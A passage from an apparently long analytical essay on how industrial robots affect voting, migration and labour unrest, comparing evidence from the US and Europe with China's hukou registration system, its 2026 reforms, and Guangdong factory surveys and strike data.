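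They did not measure mobility. Their data are county totals, and their controls include each area's population, age and education but not how many people moved or could have moved. The swing could therefore partly reflect changes in who lived in each area, especially as the people who stopped arriving were educated, a group that leaned Democratic in 2016.

A rough calculation suggests that this effect was small. On the population estimates above, the gap in exposure between the two counties, 0.66 robots per 1,000 workers, would slow growth by about 0.5 points in a decade. Suppose that 500 fewer newcomers, 60% of them Democrats, therefore arrive in an evenly split county of 100,000 voters. Their absence would raise the Republican share by 0.05 points, from 49.95% to 50%, far less than the estimated swing of 0.4 to 0.9 points. Composition could still matter more if robots changed who came and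 went without much changing the total.

Another possibility is that some people stopped voting. Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023) studied turnout in federal elections from 2000 to 2016. Robots and import competition reduced incomes by similar amounts, but turnout fell only in counties exposed to robots. In a county with 500 voters for each party, the Republican share would rise to 52% if 40 Democrats stayed at home, even though nobody switched parties. A survey experiment in the same paper suggests that turnout differed because people had different beliefs about whether government action could help after each shock. Someone who thinks that politicians can stop imports but not robots has less reason to vote after a robot takes her job. In Clark and colleagues' model, she would have neither exit nor an effective voice.

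### Robots and the radical right in Europe

Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied Western Europe using surveys of individual voters instead of area results. They estimated which occupations someone of each respondent's age, sex, education and region would probably have held before robots spread, then combined this with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was adopting robots. They did not rely on respondents' current jobs because someone who had lost factory work to a robot might now be a security guard and appear unaffected.

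People with higher exposure on this measure were more likely to support the populist radical right, the parties that combine nationalism, opposition to immigration and hostility to established elites. The measure indirectly captures part of occupational mobility, because it counts people who have moved into other work as exposed. But it does not show whether they could have found equally good work or moved to another region. A displaced welder who found a better job may have the same exposure score as one who never worked again. The European evidence is better than the American evidence on who changed their vote, but it does not show whether being unable to leave was the reason.

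Other European results are mixed. *Why Populists Neglect Automation* (Chaudoin and Mangini, 2021) cites several studies that link exposure to automation with support for populists or for restrictions on trade and immigration, and one that found more support for mainstream parties. It also cites evidence from surveys between 2002 and 2012 that exposed Europeans were more likely to favour redistribution, and another study that found no such effect.

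### Whom voters blame

Robots may have increased Trump's vote, but he hardly campaigned against them. According to Chaudoin and Mangini, by April 2020 he had mentioned automation, robots or technology in 29 tweets and trade or tariffs in at least 528. One explanation is that many voters did not recognise the cause of their losses, as Frey and his co-authors suggest.

Yet when interviewers ask directly, many people name technology. In a 2014 survey of Americans without jobs, cited in *Political machinery*, 35% gave machines as a reason they were not working and 32% gave jobs going overseas. In 2017, 58% of Americans said there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can replace with machines, even if the machines are better and cheaper. But few people raise the subject unprompted. In the 2016 American National Election Studies, only 3 of 3,650 answers about the country's most important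 problem mentioned automation or technology.

Chaudoin and Mangini think voters can understand the cause and still prefer to act against trade. In their model, a citizen can help the losers from an economic change in two ways. A direct restriction, such as a tariff or a limit on automation, reduces the change itself, while a transfer, such as unemployment benefit, compensates people afterwards. In their example, two groups each start with an income of 10, and the change raises the winners to 22.5 and lowers the losers to 7.5. Raising the losers to 8.5 with a transfer costs the winners about 1.7, since some of the money is lost along the way. Doing the same with a restriction costs them 5, because it destroys much of the gain.

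A citizen who cares only about incomes would choose the transfer here. But many people also want their country to make its own goods, and they may choose a tariff despite its cost because it also reduces imports. Limits on automation have a second cost, because the United States exports the technology. People who want domestic production would therefore support tariffs against imports but compensation for people displaced by American robots.

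Chaudoin and Mangini tested this by showing Americans a realistic news article about layoffs at a car plant. The job losses were the same in every version, but they varied whether machines or other workers had taken the jobs, and whether those machines or workers were American or foreign. Respondents gave more weight to redistribution when American machines had replaced the workers and more weight to tariffs when the jobs had gone abroad. Their answers shifted back towards restriction if the machines were foreign, and towards redistribution if the jobs had gone to another American state.

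These results show the relative support for the two remedies, but not how strongly people wanted either. They also suggest that Americans might become more hostile to robots if more of the robots came from China.

*Restrict foreigners, not robots* (Wu, 2023) found, less reassuringly, that people in a survey experiment responded to the threat of automation by supporting measures against outsiders that they thought would improve wages and job prospects at home. A decade of surveys shows that Americans like technology even though they worry about losing jobs to it. Chaudoin and Mangini offered a separate remedy for each cause, tariffs for imports and regulation for machines, which may be why their respondents did not react to automation with hostility to foreigners. People who like technology may want either compensation or restrictions on foreigners, depending on which a survey offers.

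Other experiments found that information about automation had little effect on people's views. Baobao Zhang, quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019), ran three of them and concluded that making people more aware of automation did not reduce their opposition to globalisation or increase their support for policies to prepare workers. If people opposed trade only because they had mistaken the cause of job losses, correcting the mistake should have had more effect.

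Opponents of offshoring can point to foreigners who gain the jobs, but opponents of automation have no such group to point to. Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc argue in *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects* that this makes offshoring politically powerful. Workers could target robot owners, as they targeted farmers in 1830, when a labourer usually knew the man who had bought the threshing machine. A worker in a modern car plant is less likely to know who decided to buy the robots.

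Politicians may also have little to gain by raising the subject. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. In the group that read no political message, 61% expected industrial robots to reduce jobs and 64% wanted politicians to act on automation and AI. Others read a statement from an invented politician. Pessimistic statements increased demand for action by 6.7 points, but optimistic or balanced statements made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. About 43% of all respondents said they would sign one, but only about 3% did.

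None of these experiments shows whether people who could not move reacted differently. Bisbee and Rosendorff found that immobility made workers more hostile to trade and immigrants, but they studied workers exposed to Chinese imports. An equivalent test for robots would compare exposed workers who have many similar jobs within reach with those who have few. It would also need to record whether they voted, since a fall in turnout could hide discontent among workers with few alternatives.

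## China's household registration system and how workers adjust to shocks

Under China's household registration system, the hukou, the police register every citizen at birth in one place, usually where the parents are registered. Local governments have long reserved the best schools, insurance and housing for people registered with them. A migrant can take a job in another city and still depend on a county she left 20 years ago for her pension. England had a similar rule in 1830, when a farm labourer could leave his parish but could normally claim poor relief only where he had legal settlement.

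*Beijing's Hukou Reform Is Not Welfare-Oriented*, by Nye and Sun, reports that just under 360 million people, more than a quarter of the population, lived away from where they were registered in November 2025. Many had moved because factory jobs paid more, industrial growth took farmland, and better farming needed fewer workers, as Jiang and Li recount in *COVID-19, Migrants, and Automation in China*. In 2021, 292.5 million people with rural registration did non-farm work outside their home township, about 39% of the national workforce.

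### What registration controls

Compulsory schooling, which runs to the end of junior secondary school, is now one of the services more open to migrants. Cities taught 12.74 million migrant workers' children at this level in 2025. The share attending public schools rose from 75.5% in 2015 to over 95% in 2024, according to *新政须落地 同城共成长* (Li, 2026), an article in China's main education newspaper. Nurseries and senior secondary schools have fewer places for them.

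University entrance is much harder to open to children without local registration, because exam papers, pass marks and admission quotas depend on the province of registration. Beijing lets most of these children sit only the exam for vocational colleges. *Will reluctance from local government undermine reforms to China's hukou system?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a couple who work for a bank and an insurance company and have lived in Beijing for more than 20 years without obtaining registration. Their 12-year-old son was due to start at a school 120 kilometres away in September 2026, and he will have to take the university entrance exam in Liaoning, the north-eastern province where the family is registered.

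Pensions differ even more. In 2022 the scheme for urban employees paid an average of about 3,600 yuan ($542) a month, and the scheme for other residents paid about 205 yuan ($31), a difference of roughly 41,000 yuan a year. A migrant in the employee scheme draws her pension in her home province unless she has contributed for ten years in another single place. Someone who works in several rich coastal cities without staying ten years in any of them can therefore contribute at those cities' high standard but receive a pension based on a poor home province's lower standard.

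Medical insurance has a similar gap. A migrant's reimbursement rate depends on where she is enrolled, even if she falls ill elsewhere. If her home county refunds 50% of hospital costs and the city where she works refunds 75%, a 20,000-yuan bill would cost her 10,000 yuan and a colleague with city insurance 5,000.

Rural registration also has value because it comes with rights to village land. Liu Yulin, a migrant in the provincial capital Nanchang, could have registered there from April 2020, when the city dropped all its conditions. According to the People's Daily report *从流入到融入 变他乡为吾乡* (2026), she declined because she and her husband feared they would have nowhere to return to. The law stops a village from taking land back during a contract, but the current round of contracts had only a few years left. When she became pregnant in 2021, she took two days off for each check-up and rode a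 coach for more than three hours to her home town, because some tests in Nanchang would have cost her about 2,000 yuan. By her second pregnancy, in 2025, Nanchang gave her the same discounts as local women without asking her to register.

Rural migrants would have to give up their land to register in a city, but they can keep it while working there, so many work in a city for years and never register. Those who live in small towns have even less reason to register, since the services they would gain are poor.

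The central government writes the general rules, but police run the register in each prefecture, a city with its surrounding counties. City governments decide whom to admit and, within limits, what to offer everyone else.

### From detention to points

The hukou system took its lasting form in 1958, when a national law divided the population into agricultural and non-agricultural households and required official permission to move from the countryside to a city. Famine began the next year. City residents received state grain rations, while the rules kept villagers from leaving to find food. Tens of millions of people died, nearly all of them rural. Nye and Sun argue that hukou determined who died in the famine, though it did not cause it.

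After 1978 the government needed villagers in the new factories. It let peasants settle in market towns from 1984 and introduced temporary residence permits in the following years. A migrant without a permit still risked arrest. In 2003 police in the southern city of Guangzhou detained Sun Zhigang, a 27-year-old who could not produce one, and he was beaten to death in custody. That year, public outcry led the State Council, China's cabinet, to abolish the system of detaining migrants and sending them home. Police had treated migrants this way for years without such a reaction. The labour scholar Eli Friedman, in Jacobin's *China's Hukou System Is Stubbornly Resistant to Reform*, notes that the anger came after people learned that Sun was a university graduate and not an ordinary migrant worker.

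The next large change came in 2014, when the State Council ended the distinction between agricultural and non-agricultural households and promised residence permits that would give migrants access to some services. It removed limits on registration in towns and small cities, relaxed them in medium-sized cities and let big cities set conditions, according to China Daily's *国务院进一步推进“户籍制度改革* (2014). A later plan aimed to register 100 million more people in cities. The official task list, *《推动1亿非户籍人口在城市落户方案》主要目标任务分工* (2018), set a pace of 13 million a year, so that 45% of the population would hold urban registration by 2020.

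The biggest cities chose points systems, which rank applicants by factors such as years of work and insurance payments. Shanghai's city government (2016) combined points with strict control of the city's population and gave migrants services in steps, based on the length and legal status of their residence and work there.

Across 332 cities, Zhang Jipeng and Chen Zhu's index of how hard it is to register fell from 98.8% in 1999 to 12.6% in 2024. Only nine cities, led by Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, still scored above 50%, but they took in more than a third of all migrants who crossed a provincial border in 2020.

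### The State Council's opinion of May 2026

In May 2026 the government tried a different approach, which was to leave registration alone and detach services from it. The State Council (2026) told local governments to provide basic services to everyone who lives in a place:

- Cities that cannot offer a migrant child a public school place must pay for one elsewhere.
- Local governments must drop every hukou restriction on joining employee insurance where a person works, and must subsidise migrants' medical insurance at the local rate.
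- More cities should admit families with stable jobs and homes to public rental housing, and judge them by years of work and residence and by housing need.
- Where places are short, a city may ration them by points for a limited time. It may count years of work and residence but may not require a degree, a job title or a record of tax payments.

By the planning agency's count, governments already provided about three quarters of the 81 services in the national standard based on where people live. Sichuan already did so for 64 of its 84 services when it adopted its own plan, according to Zhang Shoushuai (2026), in *四川推行常住地提供基本公共服务*. The province plans to have the new system broadly in place by 2030. Its task is easier than the coast's because 87.5% of its 20.7 million migrants come from elsewhere in Sichuan, and a provincial government can move money within its own borders.

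The coastal province of Guangdong has gone further on registration. Southern Metropolis Daily's *珠三角户籍改革* (2026) reported in October that Foshan was ending its points system and that nine cities in the region would recognise one another's qualifying years, so workers who move between them would not have to start over.

BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, pointed out that the national opinion has no timetable and that local governments seem free to set their own pace. The State Council also promised access to several services only for people who "meet the conditions", which cities can define. It repeated the existing policy on university entrance.

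The insurance reform also does not reach many of the people who need it most. The government estimates that 40% of urban workers have flexible jobs without a labour contract, and Friedman thinks migrants are heavily over-represented among them. A delivery rider now has the right to join the employee scheme where she works, but no employer has to enrol her. The State Council asked officials to study how to bring such workers into the pension scheme.

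### What the largest cities still withhold

Beijing has kept a population limit of 23 million since 2015 and had 21.83 million residents in 2024. The city grants local household registration to about 6,000 people a year through a points system. The lowest successful score rose from 90.75 in 2018 to 117.33 in 2025, according to Caixin's *Beijing's Youth Workforce Shrinks as City Enforces Strict Residency Limits* (2026). Only 7.08% of applicants succeeded in 2025, which implies about 85,000 applications. Transfers from elsewhere added 80,400 people to Beijing's register in 2024, and the points system accounted for less than a tenth of them. Other routes include a quota for university graduates.

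The limit has had the effect Beijing wanted, but it has hurt employers. The migrant population fell by 432,000 between 2015 and 2024, partly because some migrants became registered residents. The number of employed residents fell from 11.63 million in 2020 to 11.18 million in 2024, and low-paid service businesses cannot find enough staff. People in their twenties made up 11.4% of residents in 2024, about half their share in 2015. The registration rules are only part of the cause, since falling birth rates and the planned removal of industries from the city also contributed.

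The May opinion does not require Beijing to lift the limit. The State Council told the largest cities to expand services in line with their population targets, and schools there can still favour registered families. Shanghai's districts give places first to children registered at the address where they live, then assign migrants' children to whatever places remain.

Public rental housing is scarce even in cities that are open to newcomers. Changsha, a provincial capital in central China, has about 19,000 government-built rental flats in its main districts, and more than 97% of them are occupied. Local applicants wait years for one, so migrants who gain the right to apply benefit little for now.

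### Whether looser rules let workers reach new jobs

The surge in Chinese exports that closed factories in American towns created jobs in China. Around the time China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, the central government began to let prefectures change their household registration (hukou) rules. In *International Trade Liberalization and Domestic Institutional Reform*, Tian (2020) asked whether places that gained more from exports made these rules easier on migrants.

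She collected 917 local regulations on migrants from 1995 to 2007 and scored each one by whether it helped or hindered them. One regulation might require employers to pay overdue wages, and another might order the removal of migrants from rented rooms. She checked her coding with a text-analysis program. She then measured exposure to trade as researchers do for American towns, but used cuts in foreign tariffs instead of rising imports.

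Between 2001 and 2007, 162 of 340 Chinese cities loosened their household registration rules to some degree. Among the 250 prefectures in the main comparison, the score for friendliness to migrants rose by 0.25 standard deviations more in the most exposed third than in the least exposed third. The two groups had similar scores before 2001. Prefectures with higher demand for migrant workers responded more strongly.

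This difference is modest, and it is based on written rules, which governments may not have enforced. Tian looked for signs of enforcement in 2005 and found that migrants had better wages, contracts and insurance in places with friendlier rules, even after she allowed for conditions among local workers. More migrants also went to places with growing exports, but she could not separate the effect of the rules on these flows from the effect of the new jobs.

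Other economists have estimated the economic losses from these barriers. Yuan Zi, who also studied China's entry into the WTO, found that more labour moved towards opportunities where hukou rules were looser, and that the country would have gained more from trade without the restrictions. Trevor Tombe and Xiaodong Zhu concluded that barriers to movement lower national productivity by keeping too many people in places and sectors where they produce less. Models of this kind infer barriers from how few people move given the gap in incomes, so they also count as barriers things that no government can reform, such as a wish to live near ageing parents.

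Migration into cities seems to raise the wages of registered residents. Jiang and Li cite research by Combes and colleagues that found large gains. Residents' objections to newcomers therefore make more sense as a concern about hospital beds and university places than about pay.

Tian found that governments relaxed the rules when local factories needed more workers. This implies that a city whose factories replace migrants with robots has less reason to relax them, and may prefer the stricter rules. She did not test this implication. The central government issued the May opinion while Chinese factories were installing robots quickly, so central policy may outweigh local incentives.

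### When migrants could not travel

Restrictions on movement can also cause automation. An employer who cannot get workers has a reason to buy machines, regardless of wages. Jiang and Li test this idea in a working paper on the pandemic, when China's "zero-COVID" policy closed cities without warning. The authorities locked down Wuhan for 76 days in 2020 and Shanghai for about 61 days in 2022. Between lockdowns, people needed a green code on their phones to enter workplaces or board trains, and one contact with an infected person could turn the code red.

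Suppose a migrant costs a factory 50,000 yuan a year and a robot that does the same job costs 60,000. The factory keeps the migrant. But if there is a one-in-four chance that travel rules keep him away for the year, the factory risks losing output worth 120,000 yuan, though it would save his pay. Relying on him then costs 37,500 + 30,000 = 67,500 yuan on average, so the robot is cheaper even though wages haven't changed.

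Jiang and Li compared about 2,200 counties over ten years, using more than 40 million patent records. They identified robotics patents by searching for words such as "robot" and "manipulator". After the pandemic began, robotics patents rose more in counties that had relied more on migrants, while other patents did not change. The effect was concentrated in counties with few spare local workers, where firms had no easy substitute for the missing migrants. In a survey in early 2020, firms in places with more migrants also reported worse labour shortages and were more likely to have raised pay.

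The migrants became more likely than other workers to hold informal jobs, and their incomes were still lower in 2022. Jiang and Li put the total loss at about 0.8% of China's 2020 output. They attribute part of the lasting loss to automation but say they cannot fully separate its effect from that of the lockdowns.

This evidence is limited partly because it concerns patents, which measure invention, and a robot patented in one county may be installed in another. Robot installations in China did nearly double between 2019 and 2022 while the rest of the world's stagnated, but Chinese electronics exports and government support for robot makers were growing too. Jiang and Li say they rule out exports, industrial policy, social distancing and changes in demand as alternative explanations.

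The size of the shock is also doubtful. The paper reports that migrant labour supply fell by nearly 60% at the peak of the restrictions, based on a household survey that compares workers in migrant-heavy sectors with others. It also cites official statistics showing 5.17 million fewer migrant workers in 2020 than in 2019, a fall of under 2%. The two figures measure different things, and an annual count can miss a labour shortage in spring. But the gap is too wide for 60% to describe the share of labour most factories lost over the year.

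The finding fits research on places that gained migrants. Danzer and colleagues found that when Germany's allocation policy sent more low-skilled immigrants to an area, firms there patented less automation. Imbert and colleagues found that migrants from the countryside made production in Chinese factories more labour-intensive. It is therefore fairly likely that cutting off migrants encourages automation, though the evidence for a lasting effect in China is weaker. The restriction in China was the travel bans, not the hukou itself, but Jiang and Li argue that the hukou made the country depend on workers who live far from home, which is why the bans hit factories so hard.

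### Who gains from the restrictions and who would pay

Friedman names two groups with a strong interest in the present system. Exporters want cheap labour, and registered residents of rich cities want first claim on good hospitals and universities. City governments also benefit, because they get workers in their healthiest years while villages bear much of the cost of raising them and caring for them in old age. If Beijing's universities admitted applicants on equal terms, the children of the officials who write the rules would face more competition.

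Services also cost money, and local governments pay for most of them. Under pension rules from 2009, a worker who moved to another province took her own savings with her, but only part of what her employer had paid into the common fund. Employers paid in 14% to 20% of her contribution wage, and at most 12% could follow her. If her contribution wage was 60,000 yuan a year and her employer paid 16%, then 9,600 yuan a year went into the fund and 7,200 could follow her. The other 2,400 stayed behind, which left a shortfall for the province that would support her in retirement.

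In the May opinion, the State Council said that central grants and quotas of building land should take more account of where people actually live, which would benefit cities that receive migrants. But the State Council promised no new spending, so Nye and Sun expect other jurisdictions to lose money. If those are places that people have left, the remaining residents will be like those of a shrinking American town, with fewer people to pay for the same roads and clinics.

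Raising every migrant's benefits to the urban level would be far more expensive. Lifting one million pensioners from 205 to 3,600 yuan a month would cost about 41 billion yuan a year. Nye and Sun multiply the pension gap by the nearly 360 million people living away from their registered place and conclude that China cannot close the gap. This overstates the cost, since most of the 360 million are not pensioners and some already belong to the better scheme. Nye and Sun predict that governments will trim the privileges of registered city residents and leave more services to the market.

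Friedman disagrees about what China can afford. The country is richer than ever, its social spending is low for its income, and he thinks cities with falling birth rates will soon lack children to fill their schools. Li's figures, however, show the largest age groups now moving from primary into secondary schools, where places are short. In 2024 Liu Shijin, a former deputy head of the State Council's research centre, proposed a stimulus of at least 10 trillion yuan, about 7% of a year's output, centred on public services and with migrants among the main beneficiaries. That would probably pay for a large improvement. The disagreement is therefore mostly about political will, which Friedman doubts China's leaders have, because Xi Jinping has warned against "welfarism" and the Communist Party does not tolerate the labour movements that might demand more.

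Migrants cannot vote out a city government that excludes them. Their main influence has been economic, through employers who need them, and it falls when a shock removes their jobs. In 2020 many went back to their villages because they had no wages and could not afford city rents. Migrants who go home no longer count as the city's problem, and land like that which Liu Yulin refused to risk gives them somewhere to go. Hirschman's argument that exit reduces protest suggests that returning home has made downturns safer for city governments. Researchers cannot test this with election results in China, so they have to use strikes, labour disputes and surveys of workers.

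## Fear of robots and labour disputes in China's factories

The survey of Chinese workers most relevant to mobility was done in Guangdong, where local governments began subsidising robots in 2014 under the slogan "replace humans with robots". In *Little to Lose* (2025), Wu and Sun compared workers who had a local hukou with migrants registered elsewhere. The migrants had fewer rights and poorer benefits, yet worried less about losing their jobs to robots.

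### What factory workers thought of the machines

Shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, Wu and Sun surveyed 2,445 production workers and more than 600 firms in 19 cities. They also visited 34 factories over four months and interviewed managers and workers at 76 companies. In the survey, 36% of workers said their department had introduced industrial robots.

Most workers who had experienced automation thought it had improved their jobs. The work had become less strenuous for 63% of them and less dangerous for 54%. Pay had risen for 28% and fallen for 7%. Only 2% of the workers in the survey said their firm had laid them off or reassigned them because of new technology in the previous two years. Even so, 47% thought a machine could take over their job within five to ten years.

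A shortage of workers helps explain the calm. About 93% of the firms had trouble recruiting, and one state-owned maker of car electronics lost 50% to 60% of its production workers every year. A firm with that much turnover can automate without dismissing anyone. Some managers told Wu and Sun that they preferred leaving vacancies unfilled to laying people off, which could cause disputes. Firms estimated that a typical robot system could do the work of about four people, so jobs were disappearing even though few workers had lost theirs. American factories facing Chinese imports also shrank largely by hiring fewer young people.

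### Why fewer rights can mean less fear

Wu and Sun attribute the migrants' calm to their exit options. How easily another job can replace the current one depends on what the current one provides, and a migrant's job usually provides little beyond pay. In Shenzhen, employers had to pay 6% of a local worker's salary towards medical insurance, but could buy a cheaper plan for a migrant at 0.5% or 0.4%. On a salary of 5,000 yuan a month, that is 300 yuan for the local worker and 20 to 25 yuan for the migrant.

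Suppose a local worker's pay and benefits are worth 6,000 yuan a month, while a migrant at the next machine gets 5,100. A food delivery company offers 5,300 yuan and no insurance. The migrant would be better off taking the delivery job, but the local would lose 700 yuan a month. A robot that replaced both would therefore harm only the local, although the migrant was worse off to begin with. Migrants whom Wu and Sun interviewed often mentioned delivery, ride-hailing, and insurance or property sales as work they might do next.

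Migrants can also move elsewhere for work. They have already left home once, and factory jobs might still be available in provinces where robots were spreading much more slowly. Many have village land to return to. Staying in the city is also expensive for them. Public schools in one area did not admit migrants' children, so one worker's child attended the cheapest private school there, which charged 6,000 yuan a term. A public school back home charged 47 yuan a year.

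Protection also makes local workers more expensive to employ, so a firm choosing between two equally skilled people has a reason to prefer the migrant, and a firm buying a robot saves more by replacing the local.

So improving migrants' rights could make them more afraid of robots, depending on how they got those rights. Better insurance from an employer makes the current job more valuable, so workers would lose more in a layoff. If school places depended on living in the city, as the State Council proposed in May 2026, migrants' children would keep their places after a parent was laid off. But they would lose them if the family moved away, so migrants might become less willing to look for work elsewhere.

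### How much exit options explain

Wu and Sun tested their explanation with a mediation analysis, which divides a difference between two groups into the part that runs through some intermediate factor and the part that does not. They asked workers how worried they would be about losing their job if their firm automated, and how easy it would be to find another job with similar pay. They then estimated two equations:

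Ease = a × Migrant + controls

Worry = c × Migrant + b × Ease + controls

Migrant equals 1 for a worker without local registration and 0 for a local. The controls include age, sex, education, years with the firm, any plans to leave, and the firm's size, profits, ownership and industry. The part of the difference between migrants and locals that runs through exit options is a × b, and the total difference is c + a × b.

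| Link | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Migrant status to ease of finding a similar job (a) | +0.080 | 0.037 |
| Ease of finding a similar job to worry (b) | −0.425 | 0.026 |
| Migrant status to worry, through ease of finding a job (a × b) | −0.034 | 0.016 |
| Migrant status to worry, by other routes (c) | −0.085 | 0.033 |
| Migrant status to worry, in total | −0.119 | 0.037 |

The difference is small. If each step on the answer scale counts as one point, migrants are on average about 0.12 points less worried than similar locals, and exit options account for about 30% of that difference. One further level of education reduces worry by about 0.14 points in the same model, counting both routes.

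The other 70% may still have something to do with exit options, because the question asks only about finding a job with similar pay. A migrant's answer might not reflect that they could go home and farm, or that they expect employers to prefer cheaper workers. The remainder could also be due to personality, since people who leave home for work may be less anxious than those who stay.

The strong link between exit options and worry (−0.425) also calls for caution, because both answers came from the same person at the same time. A pessimist would probably say both that she was worried about robots and that she would struggle to find another job, which would produce a link even if exit options had no effect on fear. Other factors matter too. Long-serving workers tended to think they would find it harder to get a similar job, yet they worried less about robots, presumably because seniority made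 them feel secure.

### How far the survey can be trusted

Wu and Sun had to distribute their questionnaires through local offices of a government bureau. They filled quotas of firms in each city instead of drawing a random sample, so their percentages may not describe Guangdong's workforce. They argue that if the bureau had interfered, it would have exaggerated the harm from robots, which is the opposite of what they found. Workers may still have been reluctant to complain on a government-distributed form. If migrants were more cautious than locals, the survey would make them look calmer than they were.

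The survey also left out people who had already lost their jobs. Migrants who had lost theirs may have gone back to their villages, so if robots had displaced migrants more often than locals, the worst-affected people would be missing mainly from the migrant group. Wu and Sun doubt that this mattered much at the time, since 87% of firms said automation had led to no layoffs.

The labour shortage is a bigger limitation. Workers who see many vacancies have little reason to fear a robot, and their answers do not show how they would feel in a slump. Shortages persisted in 2023, when one of the researchers returned to Guangdong and 71.6% of the manufacturers in a new survey reported them. But that survey covered firms, so it does not show whether workers had become more worried. Neither survey measured protest, and migrants who do not fear robots may still strike over unpaid wages.

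### What happened to jobs and pay as robots spread

Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024), in *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, followed 7,098 non-farm wage workers in China from 2010 to 2016. Like the American studies of robots, they measured each city's exposure from its earlier mix of industries, and they used robot adoption in Europe to separate the outside shock from local conditions.

A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots reduced a worker's chance of having a job by 5.4 percentage points, compared with an average employment rate of 81%. People who kept working earned 7.8% less per hour and worked about 8% longer. For example, a worker who earns 20 yuan an hour for 220 hours a month makes 4,400 yuan. After changes of this size, she would earn about 18.4 yuan an hour for 238 hours, so her annual income would change little even though her hourly pay fell.

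Employment fell most among less educated workers, dropping by 7.2 points for people with at most a middle-school education, while people with at least three years of college showed no clear loss. Workers under 25 became more likely to take technical training, and some workers over 45 retired early. Like American factory workers facing robots, they mostly adjusted without moving. Exposure had no significant effect on where people worked in any age or education group.

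An earlier version of the research, *Is an Army of Robots Marching on Chinese Jobs?* (Giuntella and Wang, 2019), compared 31 provinces in 2010 and 2015 and found that migrants' share of the population fell by 0.13 standard deviations for each standard deviation of robot exposure. Both results can be right if robots discouraged new migrants from coming while people already in the city stayed. However, the provincial result rests on only 62 observations.

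Workers in Guangdong may have been cheerful despite these job losses because robots probably arrived there while employers were competing for staff. The 2019 version shows that Shenzhen and Dongguan, two Guangdong cities, had both the largest increases in robot exposure and the largest rises in employment relative to population, though official population figures leave out many migrants, which may exaggerate those rises. The survey also covered people in work, whereas Giuntella and colleagues kept following workers after they lost their jobs.

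Neither version compares migrants with locals, so it is unclear whether migrants were right to worry less or lost as many jobs but had lower expectations.

### Routine jobs and moves between occupations

Niño Zarazúa and Wang (2026), in *Automation Exposure, Occupational Mobility, and Income Inequality in China*, used the same household survey for 2014 to 2022, but measured how easily a machine could do each person's work. Their index for an occupation is

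Routine intensity = ln(routine) − ln[(analytical + interpersonal) / 2],

where the three terms score how much of the job consists of each kind of task. An assembler with a routine score of 4 and scores of 2 for the others has an index of ln 4 − ln 2, or about 0.69. A manager with the scores reversed has −0.69.

People in routine jobs earned less than comparable workers, and the gap was larger for older and better-educated people. It was widest among routine workers on middle and higher incomes, so their incomes moved closer to those of lower-paid routine workers. Routine workers were also more likely to move to a higher-status occupation. This does not show that displaced workers had an exit option, because many routine workers started near the bottom, where most possible moves are upwards, and a higher-status job need not pay more.

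Niño Zarazúa and Wang also found higher incomes in provinces more exposed to imported robots, and attribute this to rising productivity and new tasks for workers. Giuntella and colleagues found lower hourly pay. The two studies cover different years and define exposure differently. Niño Zarazúa and Wang's newer result is an association, and provinces that were already becoming richer may have imported more robots. The estimates by Giuntella and colleagues are better evidence of how robots affect individual workers.

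Research cited by Niño Zarazúa and Wang found that rural migrants were concentrated in routine jobs and largely excluded from state-owned firms, which often shield their employees from layoffs. Migrants may therefore face a higher risk of displacement than locals even though they fear it less.

### Robots and strikes

The Chinese government publishes no statistics on strikes, so researchers rely on China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong non-profit that collected reports of strikes and protests, mostly from social media. It recorded 184 in 2011 and 2,664 in 2016.

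In the 2019 version of their paper, Giuntella and Wang matched these records to robot exposure in 31 provinces. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised the rate of strikes and protests by 0.29 standard deviations. The rise was 0.67 for disputes about layoffs and closures, and 0.54 for all disputes in manufacturing. The overall estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and Giuntella and Wang call their measure of strikes noisy and imperfect. The version in the *Economic Journal* omits the strike analysis.

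Part of the apparent effect of robots on strikes could also come from factories losing export orders, because the strike estimates do not control for exports. Chinese exports slowed sharply during the study period, 2011 to 2016, and some of the industries that installed the most robots, such as electronics, depended on foreign customers.

### Strikes after exports slowed

The evidence on the slowdown itself is stronger. Chinese exports grew an average of 18% a year between 1992 and 2008, but manufacturing exports grew only 3.6% a year from 2013 to 2015. *The Political Economy Consequences of China's Export Slowdown* (Campante, Chor and Li, 2019) uses the same strike records to compare 333 prefectures over those three years. To isolate falls in foreign demand, it uses changes in other countries' trade with one another in the products each prefecture exported in 2010.

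A prefecture whose exports did worse by one standard deviation, or about $841 per worker, had 0.27 more strikes per million workers. The median rate was 0.96. In a prefecture with 4 million people of working age, that is about one extra strike a year. The extra strikes were mostly in manufacturing and mostly over unpaid wages or layoffs. In spring 2015, for example, several hundred workers marched through Dongguan after a clothing factory closed overnight and its manager disappeared.

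Officially recorded labour disputes rose along with the strike records, which is some evidence that the increase was not only due to better reporting. But the organisation that compiled the strike records missed many strikes, and local censorship may have affected which ones it found.

### Whether workers who could leave protested less

Campante and colleagues found that export losses led to a larger rise in strikes where migrants without local registration made up more of the population. If exit options kept workers calm, the rise should have been smaller in these places. They estimate that where the migrant share was 10 percentage points higher, the same fall in exports caused about 0.06 more strikes per million workers, roughly a fifth of the average effect. They suggest that migrants had less access to social security and so were more likely to strike when business was bad.

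This is compatible with Wu and Sun, because fear of a future layoff differs from anger about money already owed. About 60% of the recorded strikes concerned unpaid wages. A migrant owed three months' pay at 5,000 yuan a month could find an equally good job the next day and still be owed 15,000 yuan, which she would probably find harder to recover if she left the city. Being able to find work elsewhere therefore makes it easier to accept a robot, but it does little to settle a dispute over back pay.

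Workers also find it harder to move to another job in a slump, so those who rely mainly on that option lose most of their protection. Wu and Sun interviewed migrants when factories were short of staff, whereas migrants in Dongguan in 2015 were looking for work in a city where many exporters were losing orders.

The prefecture comparison does not show whether migrants or locals were on strike, and places with many migrants also have many large factories, where strikes may be easier to organise. Campante and colleagues caution against reading the comparison as cause and effect, since they had no outside source of variation in the number of migrants.

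The Chinese evidence does not show that unrest was lower where workers could leave. In England in 1830, by contrast, the link between threshing machines and riots was weaker near manufacturing towns. A closer test in China would compare strikes by locals and migrants in the same city as their factories automated, and would separate disputes about machines from disputes about unpaid wages, which do not fit the theory.

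### How officials responded to strikes

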